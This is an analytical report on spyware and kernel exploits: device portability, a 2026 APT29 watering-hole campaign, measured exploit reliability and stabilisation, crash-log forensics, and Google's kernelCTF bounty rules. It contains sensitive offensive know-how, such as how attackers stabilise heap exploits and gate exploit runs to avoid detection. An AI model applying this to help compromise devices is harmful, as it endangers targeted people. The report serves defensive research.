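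Apple designs the iPhone, its main processor and its operating system, and offers each update to all supported models at about the same time. Android phones come from many companies, each of which adapts the kernel to its hardware, adds drivers from chip makers and issues updates on its own schedule. Two phones with the same Android version can therefore have quite different kernels.

Phones also differ in their defences. *Defects-in-Depth* (Maar and colleagues, 2024) studied public exploits for known Android kernel flaws and identified the general routes they used to turn a flaw into full control. The defences available in the main Android kernel could have blocked 84.6% of these routes. But manufacturers had left out many of these defences across the 994 phones examined, which blocked only 28.8% to 54.6% of the routes, depending on the manufacturer.

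This mostly helps attackers. Even on phones from the best manufacturer, about 45% of the routes remained open, compared with 15% if the manufacturer had used every available defense. But a route that is open on one company's phones may be closed on another's, so a developer who wants to cover both has to find a route that works on both or maintain more than one.

Dependence on particular hardware can further limit which devices an exploit works on. In December 2022 Google discovered a chain that attackers were using against Samsung phones. Jenkins, a researcher at Project Zero, analysed the kernel stage, which used one zero-day in Linux's sound system and another in the driver for Arm's Mali graphics chips. The sound flaw had nothing to do with graphics, but the attackers relied on the Mali driver to place their data in kernel memory and to defeat KASLR, so the exploit could work only on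 phones with a Mali chip. Samsung also sells many phones with Qualcomm's graphics chips, sometimes under the same model name. To cover those, the attackers would have needed another way to do both steps.

One of the fake data structures the exploit created in the kernel also had to differ between devices. Jenkins shows the version for the Galaxy S10 but doesn't list the other supported models, so the chain's full portability is unknown.

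Android's slow updates partly make up for this extra work, because attackers can often use each version of an exploit for longer. An earlier stage of the Samsung chain used a different Mali flaw, which Arm had fixed in January 2022. The fix had not reached Samsung's phones when Google discovered the chain 11 months later. Linux developers had also repaired half of the sound flaw by accident in March 2021, while tidying up the code. Nobody realised that the change improved security, so it never reached Android's kernel.

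*Solo* (2025), from the Singaporean security company STAR Labs, shows how much work it can take to move an exploit to one more phone. An intern had to adapt a working exploit for Google's Pixel 7 and Pixel 8 to the Pixel 6 Pro, which has a different Mali graphics chip. That chip lacks a feature that one of the exploit's two flaws depended on, so the intern had to redesign the exploit to need only the other flaw. In theory, the move only required finding the right addresses for the new phone, much like adding a row to the table in the 2016 iPhone chain. This was a fairly favourable case, since the three phones are successive generations from the same company. A vendor that promises to support dozens of Samsung and Huawei models, as Intellexa did, can expect to meet the problem often.

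### A Russian campaign in 2026

An attacker can also cover many phones by accepting less from some of them. In October 2026 the French security company Sekoia discovered a campaign that it attributes, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a hacking group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers planted code on legitimate websites, built imitations of others and, for one week, hijacked a Ukrainian analytics service whose script runs on thousands of sites. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* (2026) calls this a large-scale watering-hole campaign, meaning that the attackers targeted people through websites they visited instead of sending them links.

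The attackers couldn't know in advance which phones those visitors would have, so their script profiled each device and their server chose an exploit chain based on the phone and browser version (Markovic, *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits*, 2026). Sekoia posed as visitors with different devices and retrieved three chains. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) lists their targets: one for iPhones with iOS 16.7, one for iPhones with iOS 18.5, and one for Android phones with Chrome versions 139 to 145, except 143. Nobody outside the group knows why it left out 143, but the exploit may have failed there.

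The profiling script collected 394 pieces of information about each device, but hardly any of them affected which exploit the visitor received, according to IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026). Besides checking the software version, the server mainly used the data to reject devices that had no touchscreen or an implausible screen size.

The chains also differed in what they could steal. On iOS 18.5 the attackers used DarkSword, a toolkit that a commercial surveillance vendor probably developed. It combined five flaws and took messages, passwords, photos and health data. The iOS 16.7 chain used only two flaws, one of which DarkSword also used, and stole cookies. The Android chain took Chrome data and saved Wi-Fi passwords. Cookies can be enough to get into online accounts, so the group could steal useful data from older iPhones and Android phones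 without the full control that DarkSword provided. Treating the three chains as equal device support would overstate the campaign's portability.

All of the flaws were N-days, so the attackers could not use them against fully updated phones. Sekoia did not establish how many phones the attackers compromised (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*). The campaign is good evidence that a state group wanted to reach several platforms at once, but not of how well the approach worked.

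### Exploits that covered little

Other recovered exploits worked on far fewer devices. Project Zero's *A Very Powerful Clipboard* (2022) describes a partial chain that Google found in late 2020, whose kernel exploit targeted Samsung phones with the company's own Exynos chips and one version of the Linux kernel. The Galaxy S10, A50 and A51 were among the few models that had both.

Exploits that work on only a few software versions are more common, such as the 2016 iPhone chain. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, describes another from attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. This Android chain worked only on Chrome 121 to 123. He suspects that APT29 carried out these attacks with the same exploits that Intellexa and NSO had used.

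Sellers may also claim more than their code can do. DarkSword-PROV2, an iPhone toolkit, is advertised as supporting iOS 13 onwards. EconoTimes' *Code Analysis Finds DarkSword-PROV2 Paths in Two iOS Ranges* (2026) reports that an analysis found usable paths only for iOS 18.6 to 18.7.2 and 26.0 to 26.1. The article is a short, secondhand account of that analysis, so it deserves limited weight.

An exploit that supports few devices or builds can be enough for some operations. If a government knows which phone its target has, it needs only an exploit that works on that phone's current build. An exploit for the current version of a popular browser can also reach very many people, as long as the developer replaces it when the version changes. Supporting many devices and builds matters most to a vendor with many customers, and to anyone who attacks whichever phones visit a website.

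Recovered exploits are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers are more likely to catch an exploit used on thousands of people than one built for a single target, so narrow exploits are probably more common than the public record suggests. Researchers can also mistake a broad kit for a narrow one, because an exploit server normally sends a phone only the parts that fit it. In February 2025, Google had recovered only one of Coruna's browser exploits, the one for a phone running iOS 17.2. Coruna might have looked like another narrow chain if the scammers had not later put the whole kit online.

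## How often do kernel exploits work, and what makes them fail?

Measured success rates for kernel exploits range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The rate depends on the flaw, how carefully the developer has tested the exploit, and what else the target machine is doing. Nearly all the measurements come from laboratories.

### Causes of failure

Most memory-corruption exploits depend on the arrangement of the kernel heap, the pool of memory that the kernel divides up for temporary use. An exploit may need one piece of data to sit directly beside another, but other programs also make the kernel take memory from this pool and return it, so the arrangement keeps changing. For one common size of memory block, Zeng and colleagues counted about one of these operations per second on each processor of an idle test machine and almost 58,000 on a busy one. If another program takes the block that an exploit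 needs, the exploit may overwrite the wrong data and cause a kernel panic.

Zeng and colleagues also monitored the kernel while exploits ran, and found less obvious causes of failure. The kernel can pause an exploit at any moment to let another program run, or move it to a different processor, which has its own supply of free memory. The kernel also postpones some operations to save time, so the exact time of the corruption is unpredictable. Waiting longer makes it more likely that the corruption has happened, but gives other programs more time to interfere.

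Races add another kind of uncertainty, because an attacker can start the competing operations but can't control exactly when each one runs. Shehada and Qian found that the reliability of their AI-written exploits depended mainly on whether the exploit had to win a race and whether it could safely try again after losing. The least reliable, which worked in one of ten runs, had to hit an interval shorter than a millionth of a second. Another worked in only three of ten runs because background network activity disturbed its timing.

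An exploit can also fail because its assumptions about the kernel build are wrong. When Shehada and Qian's agent moved its exploits to other builds, some needed only a few new addresses. Others relied on a kernel feature that the new build lacked or had changed, so the agent had to redesign part of the exploit. These failures depend on the build rather than on chance, so the same exploit may fail every time on one phone and work every time on another.

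An exploit can also fail at the extra step of finding the addresses that KASLR and similar defences hide. Maar notes that using a kernel flaw to reveal an address risks a crash. The alternative is to use a side channel, which means inferring hidden information from indirect evidence such as how long an operation takes. Earlier side channels gave only coarse information, such as where the kernel's code begins, but Maar's research includes two that reveal the positions of individual objects in the heap.

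### Success rates before and after stabilisation

Zeng and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of these effects. They put 17 known heap flaws back into the same version of the Linux kernel and ran each exploit 5,000 times in a virtual machine. Each run continued until the exploit succeeded or the kernel panicked, so the failure rate is also the panic rate, except for a few exploits that timed out. They repeated the experiment while a web-server benchmark used about 81% of the processors' time.

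They compared three versions of the exploits. The first was a basic version without stabilisation techniques, which make an exploit less sensitive to disturbances. The second was the version security researchers had originally published, although only 12 of these worked from start to finish. The third combined several stabilisation techniques, including a new one. The averages below come from their results for each flaw.

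| Version | Idle machine | Busy machine | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (17 exploits) | 51.7% | 25.5% | 38.6% |
| Published by researchers (12 exploits) | 79.7% | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Combined techniques (17 exploits) | 96.8% | 85.1% | 90.9% |

Stabilisation clearly helps. Across both conditions, the 12 published exploits succeeded 67% of the time on average and their combined versions 91%, a relative improvement of about 36%. The paper overstates the improvement as 68% because it compares the combined versions' average across both conditions (91.15%) with the published exploits' average on the busy machine alone (54.30%).

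One published exploit, for a flaw from 2016, succeeded in 99.34% of runs on the idle machine but only 0.46% on the busy one. Testing it only on an idle machine would have made it look almost perfect. Most real devices are busier than the first machine and less busy than the second, and Zeng and colleagues warn that their two settings don't reproduce the changing workload of a machine in ordinary use.

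Success rates also depended heavily on the kind of memory error. Five of the flaws were overflows, which let a program write past the end of its memory block. Even with the combined techniques, exploits for these succeeded in an average of only 63% of runs on the busy machine, and one worked in fewer than 1%. Exploits for the nine use-after-free flaws, in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already released, averaged 97%. An overflow exploit needs two particular blocks to be next to each other in memory, whereas a use-after-free exploit only has to get its own data into the released block.

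Even experienced exploit developers can be wrong about what makes an exploit reliable. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 specialists, who had written an average of 24 complete Linux kernel exploits each. Seven believed that one popular stabilisation technique helped with every kind of heap flaw. On the idle machine, the technique improved all five exploits of the first type but made nine of the other 12 worse, cutting one's success rate from 97.64% to 0.10%. Three of the 12 published exploits, which their developers had tried to stabilise, also succeeded less often on the idle machine than the basic versions.

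This gives an advantage to well-funded vendors and anyone else who can run an exploit thousands of times and keep only the changes that help. But the experiment used virtual machines with an old Linux kernel, and the developers knew exactly which build they were attacking, so it doesn't show what a vendor would achieve on phones.

### Later experiments

Linux developers have since made some of the older techniques harder to use. The kernel now keeps more kinds of data in separate parts of the heap, so a flaw in one part can't directly damage sensitive data in another. Attackers can get around this by making the kernel reuse the same memory for a different purpose. *SLUBStick* (Maar, Gast and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which this step succeeded only 40% of the time in the commonly used parts of the heap. Failures often crashed the system. A complete exploit would succeed less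 often, because its other steps can fail too.

SLUBStick uses a side channel to detect when the kernel is about to reuse memory. This raised the success rate of the step that depends on this timing to more than 99% in the parts of the heap that use the smallest units of memory, and to 82% in those that use larger ones. Maar and colleagues then used the method to gain full control through nine real flaws on two versions of the Linux kernel, which shows that it works with different flaws and kernels. They don't report success rates for the nine complete exploits, so the 99% figure covers only one difficult step.

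*Take a Step Further* reports similarly high success rates for another family of techniques. The techniques worked with 14 of the 15 flaws tested, and their success rate on idle machines often approached 100%, particularly for use-after-free flaws.

Shehada and Qian's 2026 experiment is closer to an attack on a phone, because each exploit had to start as an ordinary Android app and get past the phone's normal defences. Seven of their 17 exploits succeeded in all ten runs, five in nine and three in eight. The other two were the unreliable races described above. The median success rate was 90%, and the rate across all 170 runs was 84%. These results came after the agent had reworked five exploits that did poorly at first.

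With so few runs, the seven perfect scores are consistent with true success rates from 72% to 100%, by Shehada and Qian's calculation, and nine successes with rates from 60% to 98%. Results can also change on real phones. One of the seven exploits worked on a Pixel 10, but the agent could not make it work on a Pixel 9 because its timing and program scheduling differ.

### Logic flaws and Copy Fail

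An exploit that uses a logic flaw can avoid most of these problems. A logic flaw is a mistake in the kernel's rules, such as a missing check, that makes the kernel do something it should have refused. The exploit may not have to arrange the heap, win a race or know any kernel addresses. If it works once, it should work every time on any build that has the same flaw and lets programs reach it.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code that became public on 29 April 2026, is a confirmed example. It lets an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file they are only allowed to read. The user can take control of the machine by altering a program that runs with administrative rights. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes the flaw as deterministic. The same 732-byte Python script works unmodified on different Linux distributions,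 and the flaw affects nearly all major ones released since 2017.

Borecraft (2026) reports that the security companies Sysdig and Sophos independently confirmed that Copy Fail can be exploited reliably on major Linux distributions. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) counted 91 public versions of the exploit on 30 April. On 1 May, two days after the flaw's disclosure, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. None of these sources gives a success rate with a number of runs, but the explanation of the flaw is good evidence of reliability because the usual sources of chance are absent, and people who had no part in the discovery got the exploit to work.

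Unit 42 says that an AI-assisted process found Copy Fail in about an hour. According to Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*, the search began with researcher Taeyang Lee's insight into how two parts of the kernel interact. A guided analysis with research code from the security company Theori then found the flaw. The hour therefore doesn't include the expertise Lee needed to know where to look.

Copy Fail had been in the kernel for almost nine years. Anyone who found it earlier could have had a reliable, portable exploit with little of the engineering that memory corruption requires. There is no public evidence that a government or spyware vendor found it earlier. The confirmations are for Linux distributions that run on servers and ordinary computers, so they don't show that the same script would work inside an Android app's sandbox.

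Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* compares the flaw with Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, two earlier Linux flaws that attackers exploited. Shehada and Qian's agent also wrote an exploit for Dirty Frag, another flaw from 2026. The exploit succeeded in all ten runs and worked without code changes on both other builds they tried. But porting one of the exploits that depended on a race condition cost more than $400 for each new build.

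### Reliability in real attacks

The best-known account of a state exploit's reliability is about EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used for years. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* reproduces a Washington Post report in which NSA employees recalled that early versions tended to crash the target computers. The crashes earned the exploit the nickname "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue screen that Windows shows when it crashes. At first, NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target. The exploit became more stable after a few years.

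The account rests on recollections, gives no crash rate, and concerns Windows computers, not phones. But it is direct evidence that a very well-funded agency used an exploit it knew to be unreliable. The NSA controlled the risk by restricting who could be targeted while its developers improved the tool. The years of improvement also suggest that the first version used may be much less reliable than later ones. A vendor that has to replace a patched exploit quickly may not have years to improve the new one.

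The exploit chain that Google found on Samsung phones in 2022 handled unreliability differently. Its kernel stage began with a race that gave the attackers a way to write to kernel memory. Jenkins calls this first primitive unreliable because each use depended on the race and on how the heap was arranged. The attackers used it only to build a second primitive, which he describes as "deterministic, highly reliable". The exploit could also check whether a write had succeeded before continuing.

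This design limits the risk to the early part of the kernel stage. Once the second primitive is in place, the attackers can read and write memory repeatedly without winning the race again. But the complete exploit can't be more reliable than its first step. Jenkins inferred the reliability of both primitives from the code and doesn't report how often either one worked. His analysis shows that the attackers cared about reliability, but we can't tell from it how reliable the exploit was.

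### What near-perfect reliability would require

If the stages of an exploit chain succeed or fail independently, the chain's success rate is the product of their individual rates. A chain of three stages that each work 90% of the time succeeds about 73% of the time. For a four-stage chain to succeed 99% of the time, each stage must work about 99.75% of the time, assuming equal rates.

The risk of at least one failure also grows with the number of targets in a campaign. Over 20 targets, a complete chain that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of never failing, and one that works 99% of the time has an 82% chance. The table starts from the success rate of each stage rather than of the complete chain.

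| Success rate of each stage | Three-stage chain | Four-stage chain | Four-stage chain on 20 targets without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 97% | 96% | 45% |
| 99.75% | 99.3% | 99% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.96% | 99% |

These figures assume that the stages of a chain succeed or fail independently, as do attacks on different targets. But failures often have a common cause. Suppose a chain always works on nine of ten equally common builds and never on the tenth. If 20 targets have unrelated phones, the chance of no failure is 12%, as before. If all 20 have the same build, the attacks all succeed or all fail, so the chance of no failure is 90%. The average number of failures is two in both cases, but in the second, an operator who sees the first attack fail can call off the other 19.

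Failures at different stages of a chain can be correlated in a similar way. A phone under heavy load may cause both the browser exploit and the kernel exploit to fail. The whole chain then works more often than the product of the two success rates suggests, because some of the failures happen on the same phones.

To support a claim that one stage is 99.75% reliable, a tester needs about 1,200 runs without a failure, four times as many as for 99%. Zeng and colleagues' 5,000 runs are enough to test exploits against this standard. With the combined techniques, only one of the 17 exploits exceeded 99.75% on both the idle and the busy machine. Six exceeded 99% on both, and all six attacked use-after-free flaws. None of the 12 exploits that researchers had published reached 99% on the busy machine.

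Laboratory measurements support near-perfect reliability for a few kernel exploits on a known build. Near-perfect reliability for Copy Fail is a strong inference from the nature of the flaw, backed by independent tests. Nobody has published a measurement of how reliably a vendor's complete chain works on real targets' phones, so claims of near-perfect reliability there are only assertions. Some vendors may still achieve it on some devices, because they can choose the most favourable flaws, reject exploits that fail too often and test the rest on the phone models their customers want to attack.

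## What happens to an operation when an exploit crashes or leaves traces?

When an exploit crashes a phone, the attacker may lose the ability to use it on other phones too. The owner may wonder why the phone restarted, and the kernel usually saves a log of what it was doing when it failed. A forensic laboratory may be able to work out from that log which part of the kernel the attacker was targeting. If researchers then find the flaw and report it, the phone's maker can fix it, and the exploit stops working on every phone that installs the update. Many crashes don't lead to a fix, because phones also crash for ordinary reasons and few owners ask an expert to look at the log.

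### The Qualcomm crash logs

Around December 2023, Serbian authorities broke into an environmental activist's Android phone with a tool from Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose products let police unlock and copy phones. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2024) reports that the tool used a zero-day affecting phones with Qualcomm chips. Amnesty recovered traces of the attack and shared them with Google, but neither had the exploit itself.

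Project Zero worked backwards from these traces (Jenkins, 2024). Jenkins had six kernel panic logs, four of them useful. Those four showed which program was running and pointed to a driver that passes multimedia work to a separate processor. One number in the logs should have been between 0 and about 6 but was over 1.7 billion. A researcher at Amnesty International noticed that, read as a timestamp, it was 17 December 2023, close to the time of the attack. Jenkins later matched it to a file's modification date, which suggested what data the attackers had placed in kernel memory.

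Jenkins still couldn't identify the flaw from the logs, so he and his colleague Jann Horn reviewed the whole driver. They found six flaws in two and a half months, and three of these resembled the activity in the logs. Jenkins thought one unlikely because it should have produced messages that weren't in the logs. He ruled out another because it affected only newer kernels than the one on the phone. Google concluded that the attackers had used the remaining flaw, CVE-2024-43047, though Jenkins says he can't prove it beyond doubt. He calls the panics "indisputable records of memory corruption", but he couldn't explain some of the exploit's other activity, which seemed to have no effect.

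The exploit evidently failed often. Kernel logs count time from startup, and three of the four useful logs record a panic within 100 seconds of the phone starting. Timestamps in two of them are 37 minutes apart. The operators probably kept trying after the phone restarted, which is easier for police holding the phone than for someone attacking it remotely. According to Amnesty International, the authorities gained privileged access. But a successful run leaves no panic log, so we can't calculate the exploit's success rate from the six panics.

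Google and Amnesty International reported the flaw to Qualcomm on 29 July 2024. Qualcomm began notifying its customers on 2 September and published a security bulletin in October, according to TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack*. The attackers' exploit therefore remained usable for about ten months after the crashes, plus however long phone makers and owners took to install the fix.

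Crash logs also helped investigators in a second Serbian case. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025) credits Benoît Sevens of Google's Threat Analysis Group with identifying the flaws, which involved USB connections. Other attackers can also learn from crash logs. Amnesty International chose not to publish all of them, SecurityWeek reported, and withheld technical details until the major Android phone makers had patches.

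### BlueKeep and the decoy machines

BlueKeep is a flaw in the Windows service for controlling a computer remotely. Microsoft fixed it in May 2019, and security researcher Kevin Beaumont set up a worldwide network of honeypots, decoy machines left open to attack, to see whether anyone would exploit it. The honeypots began crashing on 23 October. Beaumont recognised the cause on 2 November, after 66 crashes, according to TechTarget. Bushell-Embling (2019) reported in *BlueKeep exploit found in the wild* that by then every honeypot except one in Australia was crashing and restarting.

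Beaumont shared a crash dump, a copy of part of a machine's memory saved when it crashed. In *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019), the security company Kryptos Logic reports that the dump contained over 19,000 memory blocks of a type that normally numbers fewer than 100. Some held code that matched Metasploit's public BlueKeep module. The dump also contained the command that started the next stage. Kryptos Logic followed it and found that the attackers were installing a program to mine cryptocurrency.

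The crashes probably happened because real machines differed from the developers' test machines. Sean Dillon, who helped write the module and publishes as zerosum0x0, had tested it on machines without the patch for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, and SecurityWeek reports that he therefore never saw the crashes. Most real machines probably had the patch. zerosum0x0 (2019) describes the exploit as decently reliable in the lab but "lackluster" in the field.

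Microsoft (2019), which could see the problem on a larger scale, found that crashes of the remote desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day starting on 6 September, when the Metasploit module came out. The rise began eight weeks before Beaumont understood why his honeypots were failing. A company that receives crash reports from many customers can notice an unreliable exploit even if no victim contacts an investigator.

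These attackers were criminals using a free tool against a flaw Microsoft had already patched, so they lost little from the crashes. A government that tested its zero-day on the wrong machines could reveal it to the software's maker in the same way.

### iVerify's disputed iPhone crashes

A crash log is much weaker evidence when investigators have nothing else to connect it to an attack. iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name* examines crashes in the program that handles iMessage traffic on iPhones. The crashes occurred when the phone processed a nickname update, a message saying that a contact has changed their name or photo. If several updates arrived in quick succession, one part of the program could change data while another was still reading it. That can corrupt memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit without the owner touching the phone.

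iVerify collected crash data from nearly 50,000 devices between April 2024 and January 2025. The suspicious crashes made up 0.0016% of the logs, according to its table, although its text says less than 0.001%. They appeared only on phones belonging to people connected with governments, political campaigns, media organisations and technology companies. A senior European Union official received a warning from Apple about possible spyware roughly a month after such a crash. On another phone, several message folders changed about 20 seconds after the crash and were later found empty. iVerify had seen similar changes in confirmed spyware attacks but accepts that the owner might simply have deleted messages in bulk.

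iVerify has "moderate confidence" that somebody tried to exploit these phones and that at least one attempt succeeded. Apple rejects this. Its head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, called the flaw a "conventional software bug", citing Apple's own data from iPhones, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025). Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.

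Much of iVerify's argument depends on who owned the phones. Axios reports that iVerify considered six phones possible targets and saw the unusual crashes on three. If a tenth of iVerify's users were likely targets for spies, three random crashes would all fall on such people only once in 1,000 times, but if 40% were, it would happen about once in 16 times. iVerify says its users are overwhelmingly ordinary people, but it includes employees of technology companies and government agencies among them, so it's hard to know whom it counts as ordinary. High-risk users might also use iMessage differently.

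The evidence establishes a real flaw and some rare crashes, but not an attack. iVerify recovered no malicious message, exploit or spyware, and says it may have lost evidence because of the delay before it could collect data from the phones. Apple presumably has crash data from far more iPhones, but Krstić's statement gives no figures that outsiders could check. The Qualcomm logs were stronger evidence because they recorded a suspicious program repeatedly using a vulnerable driver, on a phone that Amnesty International had other reasons to think the authorities had attacked.

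### Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation through suspicious traffic on its office Wi-Fi in early 2023, not through a crash. The company collected its employees' iPhones, but the available forensic tools could not copy their full contents, so its researchers worked from backups. They found neither an exploit nor spyware in the backups, but they did find usage records for a system program that should not have been running, because Apple had retired it years earlier. The times of these records matched the suspicious traffic, so Kaspersky wrote a tool that checks other backups for the same sign.

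The spyware disappeared whenever a phone restarted, so the attackers had to keep reinfecting their targets. Each reinfection gave Kaspersky another chance to catch the exploits. Its researchers first tried monitoring messages on a Mac, but that failed. They then sent the phones' traffic through a server they controlled and recovered the attack piece by piece, including the browser and kernel exploits, the original message attachment and finally the spyware. They met in person and put their phones in airplane mode, in case the attackers were listening.

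The investigation took several months and uncovered four zero-days for Apple to fix. It also shows a weakness in the common choice to reinfect phones instead of paying for persistence, because an investigator who already suspects a phone can wait for the next attack.

### The cost of losing an exploit

An attacker can lose several flaws because of one mistake. Kaspersky's investigation began with network traffic and ended with the attackers losing zero-days from several stages of the chain. The Qualcomm investigation exposed five flaws besides the one the attackers had probably used. Some of the five could have served as replacements, or other attackers might already have been using them.

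Investigators can also use one case to find earlier victims. Kaspersky's tool works on old backups, and Amnesty International's second Serbian investigation came only months after its first. Publicity can also damage the vendor's business. Amnesty International links to news that Cellebrite had halted use of its tool in Serbia. Operation Triangulation immediately became a diplomatic matter because Kaspersky disclosed it on the day Russia's security service accused American intelligence agencies of spying on diplomats' iPhones, SecurityWeek reported.

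But an exploit can stay useful after a patch, as Coruna's older exploits did. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the kit reused two flaws from Operation Triangulation, the kernel flaw and one in the Page Protection Layer. In March 2026, CISA added three of Coruna's flaws to its list of exploited flaws and told federal agencies to install the fixes, according to The Hacker News (2026), although Apple had fixed one of them more than four years earlier. The attacker does lose access to people who update their phones, who may well include a government's most valuable targets.

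Exposure also doesn't necessarily end a surveillance campaign. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the rector of the University of Belgrade was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. It also cites investigations that found at least 14 people in Serbia were targeted with advanced spyware that year.

A vendor's customers share this risk. If several governments use the same kernel exploit and one of them crashes an activist's phone, all of them may lose the exploit. The government that took the risk bears only part of the loss, so the vendor has reason to be more cautious than any single customer.

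### Exploits that decline to run

Attackers can limit the damage by checking the phone first and stopping if the attack looks too risky. In Operation Triangulation, Kaspersky found two programs that did this. One ran before the browser and kernel exploits, and the other ran after them but before the main spyware. Both sent information about the phone to the attackers' server, which could then withhold the next stage. Kaspersky thinks they were meant to recognise researchers' devices, so that the zero-days and spyware would not get "burned". The checks protected the operation for years but didn't prevent its discovery. The attackers had chosen to target employees of a security company, and Kaspersky eventually captured the checking programs too.

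Coruna doesn't run in Lockdown Mode or during private browsing. This may have a similar purpose, though Google doesn't explain it. People who use Lockdown Mode may be more likely to take a suspicious phone to an expert. Lockdown Mode also disables some features that exploits use, so an attempt might fail.

Stopping on phones where an exploit is likely to fail reduces the number of infections, but it can reduce crashes by a much larger proportion. Suppose a government wants to infect 100 phones with a kernel exploit that works 99% of the time on 80 of them and 50% of the time on the other 20, which run a build that is harder to exploit. Every failure causes a panic.

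| | Run on all 100 phones | Decline on the 20 awkward phones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected infections | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Expected panics | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Success rate per phone targeted | 89% | 79% |
| Success rate per run started | 89% | 99% |

The cautious version causes ten fewer panics but also ten fewer infections. An evaluator who counts every targeted phone would call it less reliable, while a vendor who counts only the phones on which the exploit ran could truthfully advertise 99% reliability. This is another reason to distrust claims of near-perfect reliability that don't explain how the vendor counts phones on which the exploit didn't run.

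Whether the trade makes sense depends on what a crash costs. If one crash in 100 leads to the loss of a chain that costs €3 million to replace, the average crash costs the vendor €30,000. At €9,000 per infection, the price Intellexa charged for additional ones, the vendor loses money by attacking any phone on which the exploit works less than about 77% of the time. The 1% is a guess, because nobody outside the industry knows the real figure. A customer who urgently needs one particular phone might accept much worse odds, especially if other customers share the cost of a failure.

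### What investigators don't see

Investigators see an unrepresentative sample of attacks, because crashes and leftover traces lead them to cases. Suppose two vendors each attack 10,000 phones. One vendor's exploit causes a kernel panic in 5% of runs and the other's in 0.1%, and investigators examine one panic in every 100. They can expect to see five cases involving the first exploit, but there is a 90% chance they will see none involving the second. They might conclude that spyware exploits crash often, even though half the attacks used an exploit that rarely crashes.

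The real cases show signs of this bias. Kaspersky (2023) traced infections in Operation Triangulation back to 2019, so the attackers had avoided public exposure for about four years. Microsoft warned that attackers could exploit BlueKeep without leaving obvious traces, even though crashes revealed the known attacks. The best exploits may therefore be more reliable than one would infer from crash logs.

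Quiet failures are also hard to detect. An exploit that fails without a panic, or aborts before running, may leave less evidence than a successful infection, which puts spyware on the phone and sends data out of it. Citizen Lab's confirmed Pegasus case, for example, was a successful infection. Forensic cases therefore omit an unknown number of both failures and clean successes. They probably overstate how often exploits cause panics, but they could overstate or understate the overall success rate.

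The missing cases are compatible with near-perfect exploits but aren't evidence that such exploits exist. Crash data from a phone's maker would reduce the bias because it doesn't depend on a victim becoming suspicious, but it would miss every run that didn't cause a crash. Only the attackers' own logs, like Intellexa's, could cover those runs.

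## What must an exploit do to earn a bounty?

Google publishes the rules of kernelCTF, its bounty programme for Linux kernel exploits, so its standard is much easier to establish than a spyware vendor's. An entrant has to take control of one specific kernel build and prove it once. Google has paid extra for exploits that work at least 90% of the time and, at least until recently, for exploits that also work on a second kind of kernel. It pays nothing for stealth, and it requires entrants to publish their exploits, which would put a spyware vendor out of business.

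### Capturing a flag

Google runs the chosen build in a virtual machine and starts the entrant's program as an ordinary user inside a restricted process. The program has to gain enough control of the kernel to read a flag that only the administrator can read. *I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes doing this as a hobby project with a flaw that was already public. Anand built a local copy of the target to attach a debugger, add logging and restart after crashes. Successes on the copy didn't count because only Google's server gives out real flags, but the finished exploit did capture a flag from that server.

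However, somebody else had already captured the flag for that kernel version, and Google's usual reward goes only to the first person to do so. Zero Day Engineering's *Linux Kernel*, a glossary for people who look for kernel flaws, explains that each new version appears at a fixed time and the first valid capture wins, so entrants with a working exploit race to adapt it to the new build. This rewards fast porting, but only to one build at a time.

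An older version of the rules, from when Linux 6.1 was the current target, sets out the rest of the procedure. If nobody has fixed the flaw yet, the entrant first sends Google the flag and a hash of the exploit, a short fingerprint of the file. Google can later use the hash to check that the entrant hasn't changed the exploit, but can't work out the flaw from it. The entrant reports the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team within seven days, waits for a fix and only then gives Google the details. Finally, the entrant publishes the exploit with an explanation. Google recommends doing this 30 days after the flaw becomes public, and doesn't pay before then.

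Each submission has a separate folder for every kernel build it targets, each containing its own source code and compiled program. Someone who wants to be paid for two kernels can therefore submit two different exploits for the same flaw. Neither exploit has to recognise which kernel it is running on and adapt to it, something Coruna did on iPhones.

### What Google pays for reliability

An automatic job runs each submitted exploit repeatedly and calculates the share of runs that steal the flag. Under the older rules, an exploit that succeeded in at least 90% of runs earned a $10,000 bonus. The rules don't fix the number of runs, and they allow "a sane amount of re-runs", so a borderline exploit may get more than one chance to pass. An exploit is ineligible for the bonus if Google has to supply the address where KASLR placed the kernel.

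| Achievement | Payment under the older rules |
|---|---|
| First exploit for the current long-term-support kernel | $21,337 |
| At least 90% reliability | $10,000 extra |
| No use of unprivileged user namespaces | $20,000 extra |
| Use of a zero-day | $20,000 extra |
| Exploit for Container-Optimized OS (COS), Google's system for cloud servers | $21,000, or $10,500 if it uses user namespaces or io_uring |

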